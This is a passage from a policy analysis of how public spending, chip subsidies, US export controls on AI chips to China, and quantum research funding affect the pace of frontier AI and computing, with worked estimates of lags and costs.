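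It is also hard to tell how much of the Genesis money is additional. For 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the money would have come from unspent infrastructure funds. The same request would have cut $1.1 billion from the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of America's basic research in physics and chemistry, and shrunk the office's biology and environment programme by more than half.

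The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office as a reallocation from the Office of Science. The combined request for the Office of Science and the new offices was $116 million, or 1.4%, above the previous year's. A programme whose name suggests a race can thus be funded almost entirely with money moved from other research. The request for nuclear weapons work rose by $7.1 billion, about six times the sum for the AI and quantum office.

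Congress rejected the exchange, with both chambers turning down the $1.2 billion. The House committee gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, more than the White House had wanted for both offices combined. The Senate's draft allows up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three parts of the department, FedScoop reports. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

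Even the smaller sum was uncertain in December 2026. A stopgap law funded the Energy Department at 2026 levels, but only until 11 December. By 30 November none of the year's 12 spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and a dispute over paying for the war in Iran was complicating the talks.

Another stopgap looked most likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that the White House suggested ending it on 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a note of 3 December from the law firm Akin, points out that the later date would leave the decision to a new Congress with Democratic majorities. The White House also asked for exceptions for programmes that could not wait. Akin's summary of these exceptions lists the Artemis moon missions,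 missile defence and submarines, but not Genesis. No agreement had emerged by 3 December.

Four companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, by a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. At that rate they spend the agencies' $5 billion in two and a half days and the Senate's $468 million in under six hours. Not all of the companies' spending is on AI, and the $5 billion may cover several years. But even if all the Genesis money were spent in one year on the same machines the companies buy, it would bring a frontier capability forward by about a day and a half, according to the formula used earlier, with compute growing fivefold a year.

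Genesis was not designed to build frontier models, so comparing it with private data centres is a fair way to judge the Manhattan Project label but not the programme itself. Its projects include finding causes of chronic disease, modelling the power grid and speeding up weapons design. Microsoft has offered researchers $40 million in cloud computing over three years, which is trivial for the company but useful to a university laboratory. If the mission succeeds, scientists will get to use AI they could not otherwise afford. This might speed up other sciences, but it would have little effect on when the next frontier model arrives.

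### Did the state build the suppliers?

Defenders of national supercomputers can reasonably reply to these comparisons that a laboratory's share of today's chips is irrelevant if its earlier orders are the reason such chips exist. Governments bought accelerators early. Tianhe-1A had about 7,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2010, and Titan, an American machine at Oak Ridge, had more than 18,000 in 2012, when few other customers wanted them in such numbers. In 2017 the Energy Department gave six companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, $258 million to develop exascale hardware and required them to pay at least 40% of the total cost.

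The argument is weak for Nvidia. Video games had paid for its GPUs, and in 2012, the year Titan opened, three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern AI boom, on two ordinary gaming cards. The laboratories' orders surely helped Nvidia learn to run thousands of GPUs together, but it would very likely have learned this from AI customers a few years later.

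AMD owes the state more, because Frontier and El Capitan gave it large, certain orders for accelerators when it had almost no AI business. In late 2023, AMD began selling the MI300X, a close relative of the chip in El Capitan, to Microsoft and Meta for AI. Without the weapons laboratories, AMD might have entered the AI market later or given up. Most AI companies would still have bought from Nvidia, so the loss would mainly have affected prices and supply.

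The best evidence that national supercomputing helped private AI comes from the methods and networks that link processors, rather than from the chips themselves. When thousands of processors train one AI model, they must repeatedly add up their partial results and share the total, an operation called all-reduce. Researchers at national laboratories and universities had worked out how to do this efficiently for scientific simulations, and they included the operation in a common standard, MPI, in 1994. In 2017, engineers at the Chinese company Baidu used the technique to train neural networks faster, and credited supercomputing as its source. The fast networks that connect AI chips were also used in supercomputers for years before AI companies needed them.

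State-funded supercomputing probably brought large-scale AI forward, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody has measured the effect. Rivalry with China contributed little to this. American and European researchers developed the Message Passing Interface (MPI) together just after the Cold War, when China had no machine near the top of the world supercomputer rankings. In the following years, American laboratories wanted bigger computers mainly because the country had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and had to simulate them instead. The results spread to everyone, including the Chinese company Baidu.

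## Chips: what subsidies and export controls have done to the pace

Governments own few of the world's AI chips, but they have considerable influence over where companies make chips and who may buy them. Since 2022 the United States has paid companies to build fabs at home while restricting what China can buy. China was already subsidising its chip industry and has responded by spending more.

### Why so few companies make the best chips

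Bown and Wang (2024) estimate that a new chip factory costs around $20 billion, but a company also needs production experience. Many of a factory's first chips of a new generation fail, and engineers learn why by making more of them. A company that starts late has higher costs, so it gets fewer customers and fewer chances to learn. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States still compete to make the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of them.

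All three depend on the Dutch company ASML for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. The smallest detail a lithography machine can print is roughly

smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is about 0.3 in good factories. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and an aperture of 1.35, so they can print details of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, it can print details of about 12.

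A factory without EUV can still make small circuits by printing each layer in several slightly shifted exposures, but every exposure is another chance to spoil the chip. If a chip design has 20 critical layers and each exposure leaves 99.5% of the chips intact, about 90% of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 67% work with four.

American companies also lead in chip design and in several other kinds of chipmaking equipment, and CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes both as choke points that Washington is using against China. EUV is the tightest choke point because only ASML sells the machines. The company needed about two decades to turn the idea into a reliable product. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to produce EUV light, which it steers with mirrors in a vacuum because air and glass absorb it.

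### Two ways of paying for fabs

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to bring chip-making back to the United States. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American export controls, and has since added two larger ones.

| | US CHIPS Act | China's three national funds |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, plus a tax credit with no upper limit | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) and 344 billion (2024), together roughly $100 billion |
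| Form | Mostly grants and tax credits, later shares in Intel | Mostly shares in companies |
| Main recipients | Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron | Processor maker SMIC, memory maker YMTC and suppliers of equipment and materials |
| Results by late 2026 | Advanced processors from Arizona, with many other fabs unfinished | Competitive memory chips, many older types of chip, and processors several years behind |

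These totals leave out the American tax credit, which started at 25% of a company's investment and rose to 35% in 2025, so it could be worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion fab. They also leave out support from China's local governments, which provide much of the country's chip funding. The totals look smaller beside private spending. TSMC alone invested about $41 billion in 2025, more than the CHIPS Act's whole budget for factories.

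Most of the American money has moved production rather than improved it. TSMC's first Arizona fab started making chips in late 2024 with a process the company had used in Taiwan since about 2022. A year later, TSMC was mass-producing a much more advanced generation in Taiwan. The Arizona plant did not make any new chip available sooner, but it would be very valuable if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. TSMC announced the plant in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed, though it expected government help. The economist Pinelopi Goldberg (2024) noted that the plant was on track to meet its 2025 targets, contrary to many forecasts. The subsidies may therefore have succeeded as insurance against a disruption in Taiwan.

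Intel is a better candidate for speeding up the frontier, because it develops its newest process in the United States and is trying to catch TSMC. The government has mainly changed the terms of money it had already promised Intel. The company had won up to $11 billion under the CHIPS Act and received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, based on WIRED's reporting. In August 2025 the administration released the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million Intel shares, a stake of 9.9%.

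Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that Intel received $5.7 billion of the $8.9 billion in funding when the deal for the U.S. stake closed, and no longer had to meet the project milestones attached to it. The other $3.2 billion depends on Intel's work for a government chip programme. The deal gave Intel cash it badly needed, but the public lost its guarantee that the money would lead to finished fabs. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it can't easily use its shares to demand faster construction. By late October 2026, one new Intel fab in Arizona was running and the company didn't expect the next until 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026).

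The stake has been profitable. The Vanguard USA values it at $28.5 billion, but that includes shares Intel has not yet handed over. Kasanmascheff reports that the government had received about 299 million shares by late September, which would be worth $19.7 billion at the same price. A rising share price is poor evidence that Intel built anything sooner. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that when the government owns part of one company, it disadvantages others that may have more promise.

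The research budget was the part of the CHIPS Act most likely to advance the frontier. In 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion of it from Natcast, a non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre.

China's funds have mainly paid for catching up. A notable exception is YMTC, which state investors backed from the start. In 2022 it was among the first companies to sell flash memory with more than 200 layers of storage cells. The United States restricted its access to American equipment that same year. Chinese authorities also investigated several of the first fund's managers for corruption in 2022, so some of the money probably had less effect than the totals suggest.

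### What factories learn from each other

Subsidies could speed up the whole industry if experience in one country's factories also helps factories elsewhere. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that buy chips from contract factories. The responses cover 2004 to 2019 and record prices, quantities, chip types and countries of manufacture.

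The study estimates how fast a factory's costs fall as its experience grows. Its measure of experience, leaving out a constant that hardly matters at large volumes, is

experience = own output of this generation + 0.18 × own output of other generations + 0.14 × foreign output of this generation.

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that each doubling of experience cuts a chip factory's costs by about 22%, with a 95% range of 16% to 28%. A factory learns about seven times as much from a wafer (a silicon disc full of chips) it makes itself as from one made abroad. But far more wafers are made abroad, so the factory probably learns more from them in total than from its own. When they leave out learning from other countries and from the factory's other products, the estimated cut falls to 4.5%, because latecomers such as China start with low prices that then fall slowly. A model without foreign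 learning can't explain those low starting prices.

We can use these figures to estimate how much cutting China off would raise each side's costs. In the survey, Taiwan made 56% of the wafers and China 10%. If we treat all the wafers as one generation and suppose that China loses everything it learns from abroad, its experience falls from 22.6 units (10 + 0.14 × 90) to 10, and its costs rise by 34%. Taiwan loses only what it learns from China, so its experience falls from 62.2 units to 60.8, and its costs rise by 0.8%. The percentage increase is therefore about forty times as large for China, the follower, as for Taiwan, the leader.

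The example is exaggerated, because no export control stops all learning. Goldberg and colleagues also estimate foreign learning only indirectly, from the low prices that latecomers charge when they enter the market. They can't rule out that China subsidised its early production to keep its prices down, though they point out that every other latecomer in their data also entered at low prices. Some of the effect may come from better equipment, which the same few suppliers sell to factories in many countries, rather than from factories learning from each other.

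Goldberg and colleagues also estimated subsidies, counting any cost advantage that wages, technology and quality don't explain as a subsidy. By this measure, production costs were 6.3% below Taiwan's in China, 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea and 4.3% in the United States. On this evidence, China did not subsidise unusually heavily for the size of its market. But the data end before the third and largest Chinese fund, exclude memory chips and cover only running costs, so they would miss much of the money China spent on building fabs.

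Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled with policies much like those that worked for Taiwan and South Korea, which could get the technology because they were American allies. The finding also means that American subsidies and export controls work against each other. A subsidy race can become what they call a "race to the top" if what each country learns reaches the others, but export controls are meant to stop it from reaching China.

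### Four years of changing limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. It judged chips partly by how quickly they exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast as its best chips but exchange data more slowly, and Chinese developers bought them legally for a year. In October 2023 BIS changed the technical limits to cover these chips and required companies to notify it before selling some chips just below the new limits (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023).

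The main limit uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,830 (1,979 × 8). According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the strictest category starts at 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also fall into it if the chip's area is small enough. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. It is slow at training but has fast memory, so it is good at running finished models.

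In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI processor. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. A month later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to most of the world and limited exports of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework.

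The Trump administration reversed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much better H200 in exchange for a 25% share. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is 6.7 times that of the H20 and far above the original limit.

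In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export chips to China, if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, sellers must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and their shipments to China can't exceed half of what they ship to American users. They must also show that the sales don't divert factory capacity from American customers. That condition suggests BIS thought sales to China might reduce the supply of chips to American companies.

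### The limit on renting

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began importing so many that these countries regularly ranked among the ten largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some chips probably went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300 turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, had diverted advanced Nvidia chips.

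The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers both practices. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere abroad will give companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. Since one H100 counts for 15,832, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or about 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. It would take only 223 of the newer B300s. The rule adds up sites that work together over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between two towns. Most suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries or to Brazil, though recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month.

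A company just below that limit, with 758 chips, could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in 3,680 hours, or five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that it trained V3, its model of December 2024, in 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A model that needed 25 times as much computing, which is two years of growth at the fivefold yearly rate, would take more than ten years on the same 758 chips. The rule therefore allows for a capable small laboratory and ordinary commercial use, but it blocks frontier training at any one site if BIS can enforce it.

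Enforcement has several weak points. Chips inside the United States aren't exports, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting them there, according to the National Law Review. Once they have filed the required notice with BIS, data centres abroad may also serve the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Suppliers have to rely on what data centres tell them about their customers. However, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a refusal to answer counts as a sign that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

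The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. BIS now maintains that its rules have restricted them since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Any effect on Chinese AI will take longer than that to appear.

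### How far behind China is

The best evidence of delay in chip-making comes from Huawei, which has had phone chips made by both TSMC and SMIC. In 2018 Huawei sold a phone with a processor from TSMC's 7-nanometre generation (a label that no longer matches any size on the chip). American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The first Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, made without EUV, came out in August 2023. That puts SMIC five years behind TSMC. Analysts who examined SMIC's newest phone chip in late 2025 found that it still fell short of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which Huawei had used in 2020.

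Huawei's AI chips are also years behind Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei published plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 32,000. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, has a TPP of 36,000. If Huawei keeps to its plan, it will get close to the B200 nearly four years after that chip's release.

Output was also low. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that his office's controls worked, and Huawei planned to expand. If all 200,000 were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best model at the time, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's current stock of AI computing. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 40%, double that of a year earlier but still low for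 a chip in mass production.

The argument that China can replace foreign chips with its own rests partly on using more of them. Huawei links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system, which by Huawei's published figures is faster than Nvidia's rack of 72 top chips from the same period. The Huawei system needs about four times as much electricity, but this is a smaller disadvantage in China than in most countries because China adds power stations quickly. The 910C is a doubtful example of independence, however, because analysts who opened Ascend chips found processors from TSMC inside, which had apparently reached Huawei through another Chinese company. The new rule also makes this route harder by giving foundries fewer ways to treat a Chinese design as unrestricted.

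DeepSeek is the usual example of Chinese engineers training a model efficiently with fewer chips. Its engineers used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, activated only a small part of the model for each word and wrote special code to work around the H800 chip's slow connections. Scarcity surely encouraged some of this work. But the H800 was a legal American chip designed to comply with the first version of the controls, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

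China's total computing power has kept up better than its chip factories have. By the official count, it grew about 2.5-fold in a year, in line with worldwide sales of AI chips. If the official figure refers to 16-bit operations, China has the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies together have roughly 10.7 million. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it was the size of China's about 1.5 years earlier (ln(10.7 / 2.6) / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.5).

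The lag is shortest for finished models. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Another Epoch AI figure, about four months, is often quoted as China's lag, but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. People confuse the two measures because Chinese companies release many of the best open models. However, an American open model could shorten the open-weight lag without any change in China, and a Chinese company could keep its best model closed.

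| What is compared | Approximate Chinese lag | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process for phone chips | Five years or more | One customer and one manufacturer |
| Speed of a single AI chip | Almost four years | Huawei's plans may change |
| National stock of AI computing | A year and a half | Relies on an official Chinese total |
| Best AI models | About seven months | Tests may miss weaknesses |

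The lag shrinks at every step from the factory to the model because Chinese companies can compensate by using more chips, importing or renting foreign ones, finding better algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. Controls on factories are therefore a slow way to delay models, though they might become more effective. Chinese companies used up some of their stocks of foreign chips over these years, and the remote-access rule closes part of the rental market. If they lose both sources, the model lag should grow towards the year-and-a-half lag in computing.

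### What the controls themselves caused

China was already behind before 2022, so the controls can't have caused the whole lag. SMIC started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started making its equivalent. At the next major generation SMIC was about five years behind, so on this comparison the gap widened by roughly one year. SMIC might have narrowed the gap with the EUV machine it ordered in 2018, which the Dutch government never let ASML deliver. If so, the restrictions delayed SMIC by more than a year.

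Economists have begun to use firm-level data to study how export controls affect Chinese innovation, but the effect is hard to measure. The United States targets companies in strategic industries, which often get extra help from Beijing, so a targeted company that raises its research spending might have done so anyway. The controls also cover few products, leaving few similar ones for comparison. Companies can use stockpiles for a year or two before a shortage affects their work, and those closest to the military reveal the least about their progress. A rise in patents after a ban is therefore weak evidence that the ban encouraged invention.

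We know more about the cost to American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to these customers, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new ones in America or in friendly countries. They lost $130 billion in market value altogether. The average loss was $857 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, which implies about 150 companies. Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found lower profits and employment as well.

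Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's co-authors, has argued from such results that controls reduce the American lead. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* replies that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more than a lost sale, and that the greater danger is foreign firms supplying China instead. That is a fair point about who leads, but it doesn't address pace. If every supplier earns less, all of them may spend less on research, even if the Americans stay ahead.

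In the 1980s, the United States tightened export controls on machine tools after the Soviet Union used imported ones to make quieter submarine propellers. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* blames those controls for driving American toolmakers out of business and presents this as a warning. Japanese competition was also hurting the toolmakers, so the controls were not the only cause. The comparison with AI chips is also limited, because the toolmakers lost customers they could not replace, while Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill for most of the period since 2023.

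### Whose date moves

When chips are scarce, export controls affect who gets them. Suppose Nvidia sells China a million H200s, each equal to one H100 in TPP. China's stock rises from 2.6 million to 3.6 million, which at 2.5-fold yearly growth saves it about four months. If those chips would otherwise have gone to the five American companies, their stock falls from 10.7 million to 9.7 million, which sets them back five to six weeks. Blocking the sale would then delay China and speed up the world frontier slightly. If Nvidia could make the extra million without taking any chips from American customers, blocking the sale would still delay China by about four months but would not change the pace of the world frontier.

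Losing Chinese research slows the frontier. DeepSeek published its methods, and developers everywhere can use them. With fewer chips, Chinese researchers run fewer experiments and have less to publish. Suppose the controls remove 5% of the world's progress in algorithms, which is a guess. Using Whitfill and colleagues' figures for algorithms, and with compute growing fivefold a year, a capability that needs 100 times today's compute would arrive 13 days later. Even if the loss were four times as large, the delay would be less than two months. The controls could also speed up progress in algorithms, if scarcity led Chinese researchers to find methods that nobody with plenty of chips would have looked for.

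The evidence so far suggests that the controls have delayed China by years in making advanced chips and perhaps by months in AI models. Their effect on the world frontier has been too small to tell whether they sped it up or slowed it down. The American reversals on the H20 and H200 probably shortened China's delay without removing the incentive to replace American chips, because Chinese buyers had learned that Washington could stop sales at any time. President Trump still sees a benefit in selling weaker chips. On the day the new rule came out, he said, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*.

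Lithography could change this assessment within a decade. If the engineers in Shenzhen get their copy of ASML's machine to work in a factory, China's date will come sooner and the controls will be much less effective. Competition with ASML might later speed up progress at the frontier as well. But getting from a working prototype to factory use could take many years. ASML showed its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chips made with EUV did not reach phones until 2019.

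## Quantum research: public money, code-breaking and secrecy

Companies would buy AI chips even if there were no rival state, but quantum computers have very few such customers. IonQ, one of the best-known listed quantum companies, had revenue of $43 million in 2024. The four biggest spenders on AI data centres now together spend that much in half an hour. The Wire China (2025) quotes Edward Parker, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, who sees a decent chance that quantum technology will matter as much as the internet and a decent chance that it will fizzle out. If state rivalry can speed up any computing technology, it should be quantum computing, because private investors have the least reason to fund it on their own.

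Code-breaking complicates the test because a state that built the first quantum computer able to break codes would gain most by keeping it secret. Its targets would then keep using the broken codes, and the public might not learn of the machine for years. Something similar happened with RSA, an encryption method that such a computer could break. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an equivalent method in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found it independently and published it in 1977. GCHQ kept its own version secret until 1997, so nobody outside the secret services could use the method in the four years before the MIT publication.

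### How the attack works

RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a key. In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer could find them by detecting a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15, which run 7, 4, 13, 1 and repeat every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors. For the 617-digit numbers in common use (RSA-2048), the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve codes, which protect much web traffic and Bitcoin.

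Existing machines are far from capable of this. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) describes tests in which a public IBM machine factored only 15 and 21, which much smaller machines had factored two decades earlier. Alarming news stories deserve some suspicion. In 2024, several reported that researchers at Shanghai University had broken military-grade encryption, when they had factored a seven-digit number.

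### American programmes and private investors

Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act in 2018, with about $1.2 billion for five years of research. The act expired in 2023, and Congress had still not renewed it in June 2026, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), although committees in both chambers had approved renewal bills in April. MeriTalk's *Agencies Draft New Quantum Sensing, Networking Plans* reports that the White House was still working with Congress on renewal in late September. Agencies kept paying for quantum research from their annual budgets, but letting the main quantum law stay expired for three years suggests that the United States did not see itself as being in a close race.

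The administration moved faster than Congress. The White House order *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (22 June 2026) starts a national effort to build a quantum computer for science, citing other nations' rapid moves to challenge American leadership. Funding so far is less certain than the announcements suggest.

| Programme | Announced sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
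| Commerce Department, May 2026 | $2.013 billion | Letters of intent to nine companies, which would give the government minority stakes |
| Energy Department's Q Competition, September 2026 | $215 million | $2.5 million from the 2026 budget; the rest needs Congress's approval |
| Pentagon, October 2026 | $350 million | About $200 million for DARPA's testing programme and a conditional loan of about $150 million to PsiQuantum |

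Half of the Commerce money would go to IBM for a factory making superconducting chips, according to the Department of Commerce (2026). Eleven months before the letters of intent, IBM had already promised its first fault-tolerant machine (one that corrects its own errors as it runs) for 2029. IBM was still giving that date in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. The subsidy may help IBM meet the date, but so far it hasn't brought it forward.

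DARPA has a better claim to be funding work that would not otherwise happen. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative pays companies to show that their designs could produce a machine worth more than it costs by 2033. A company can receive up to $1 million in the first stage, $15 million in the second and $300 million in the third, in which government engineers test the hardware. Six companies have reached the third stage, each using a different kind of qubit. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed, partly because the obstacles differ between technologies. If the six companies' chances of success were fully independent, a chance of only 11% each would be enough to support that judgement (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50%). The argument for parallel attempts is at its strongest here, and few companies would pay to test five approaches besides their own.

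The Energy Department's competition works more like a prize. MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems* reports that teams share $100 million if they demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits, with further pools of $50 million at 150 and at 200. On 8 October the department published eight problems in chemistry, materials, physics and mathematics for judging the machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*. In FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*, Darío Gil, the official in charge, says he wants the United States to be "the first nation to demonstrate this capability". The department wants the demonstration by 2028, so it is aiming the prize at companies that are already well advanced.

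Most of this public money came after private investment. In September and October 2025, PsiQuantum raised $1 billion, Quantinuum $600 million and IonQ $2 billion, together about $1 billion more than the announced federal sums. Google, whose laboratory has produced some of the field's most important results, isn't among the Commerce Department's nine companies and is only in DARPA's first stage. The private-money view therefore fits quantum computing better than the lack of customers would suggest, though investors may be counting on governments to become the customers. Within two trading days of the Commerce package's announcement, shares in Rigetti rose by over 63% and in D-Wave by about 53%, Asia Times reported. Higher share prices let companies raise money more cheaply, so an announcement of public funding can draw in private funds before the government has paid anything.

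### China's $15 billion

McKinsey's *Betting big on quantum* put China's public commitments at $15.3 billion in 2022, against $7.2 billion for EU governments and $1.9 billion for the United States. Many briefings have repeated the comparison since. *China's Quantum Ambition* traces the China figure to that year's edition of McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor*. There, McKinsey described it as announced government investment, warned that data on Chinese start-ups were limited, and said the true sum was probably higher.

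Most critics think China spent less on quantum research than the reported total. About $10 billion of that total seems to be for a single national laboratory in Hefei, and Inside Quantum Technology's *China Outspending the US in Quantum Technology 10 Times Over* (2019) noted that people disputed that sum. The Quantum Insider (2026) accepts the $10 billion for the laboratory but says the total also covers university grants, satellites and a 12,000-kilometre communications network. The network and satellites help users exchange encryption keys but do not help develop a quantum computer.

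Without the laboratory, the total is $5.3 billion. Some analysts cut Chinese announcements by 60% because officials sometimes fail to deliver the money and sometimes label other work "quantum", which would leave $6.1 billion. According to a summary by quantum.security, a senior Chinese physicist believes the original total is three to four times too high, which implies $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion. These corrections probably overlap, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and none of them can account for military research. If they are about right, China had committed two to three times as much as the United States in 2022, rather than eight times as much. The Commerce package would roughly double the American figure.

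The state also matters more to the field in China than in America. Alibaba and Baidu gave up their quantum laboratories in 2023 and 2024 and passed the equipment to public research institutions. *China's State-Backed Quantum Ecosystem* describes how state-backed customers and subsidies keep quantum companies going before they have a market. One of these companies, Origin Quantum, was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of about $1 billion, a tenth of Quantinuum's valuation in 2025. Chinese quantum shares also rose after the American package because investors expected Beijing to respond, though it had announced nothing at the time.

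### What the machines can do

Budgets say little about pace, and so does the number of physical qubits. Error correction is the better measure. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, many physical qubits on a flat grid share the information of one logical qubit, and the remaining error follows roughly

logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the error rate of the physical qubits and d is the width of the grid. The threshold is about 1%. Above it, a bigger grid makes things worse because it adds more errors than it corrects. Below it, every two extra rows divide the error by the same factor.

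Google reported the first convincing result below the threshold in 2024, on a chip called Willow. Each step up in grid size roughly halved the error, and the largest grid (d = 7) failed about once in 700 cycles. Code-breaking needs a failure rate roughly ten million times lower. If each step only halves the error, the grid must be 55 wide and use about 6,000 physical qubits for every logical one. If physical qubits were good enough to cut the error tenfold at each step, the grid would need a width of only 21 and about 900 qubits, so improving the qubits helps more than adding extra ones.

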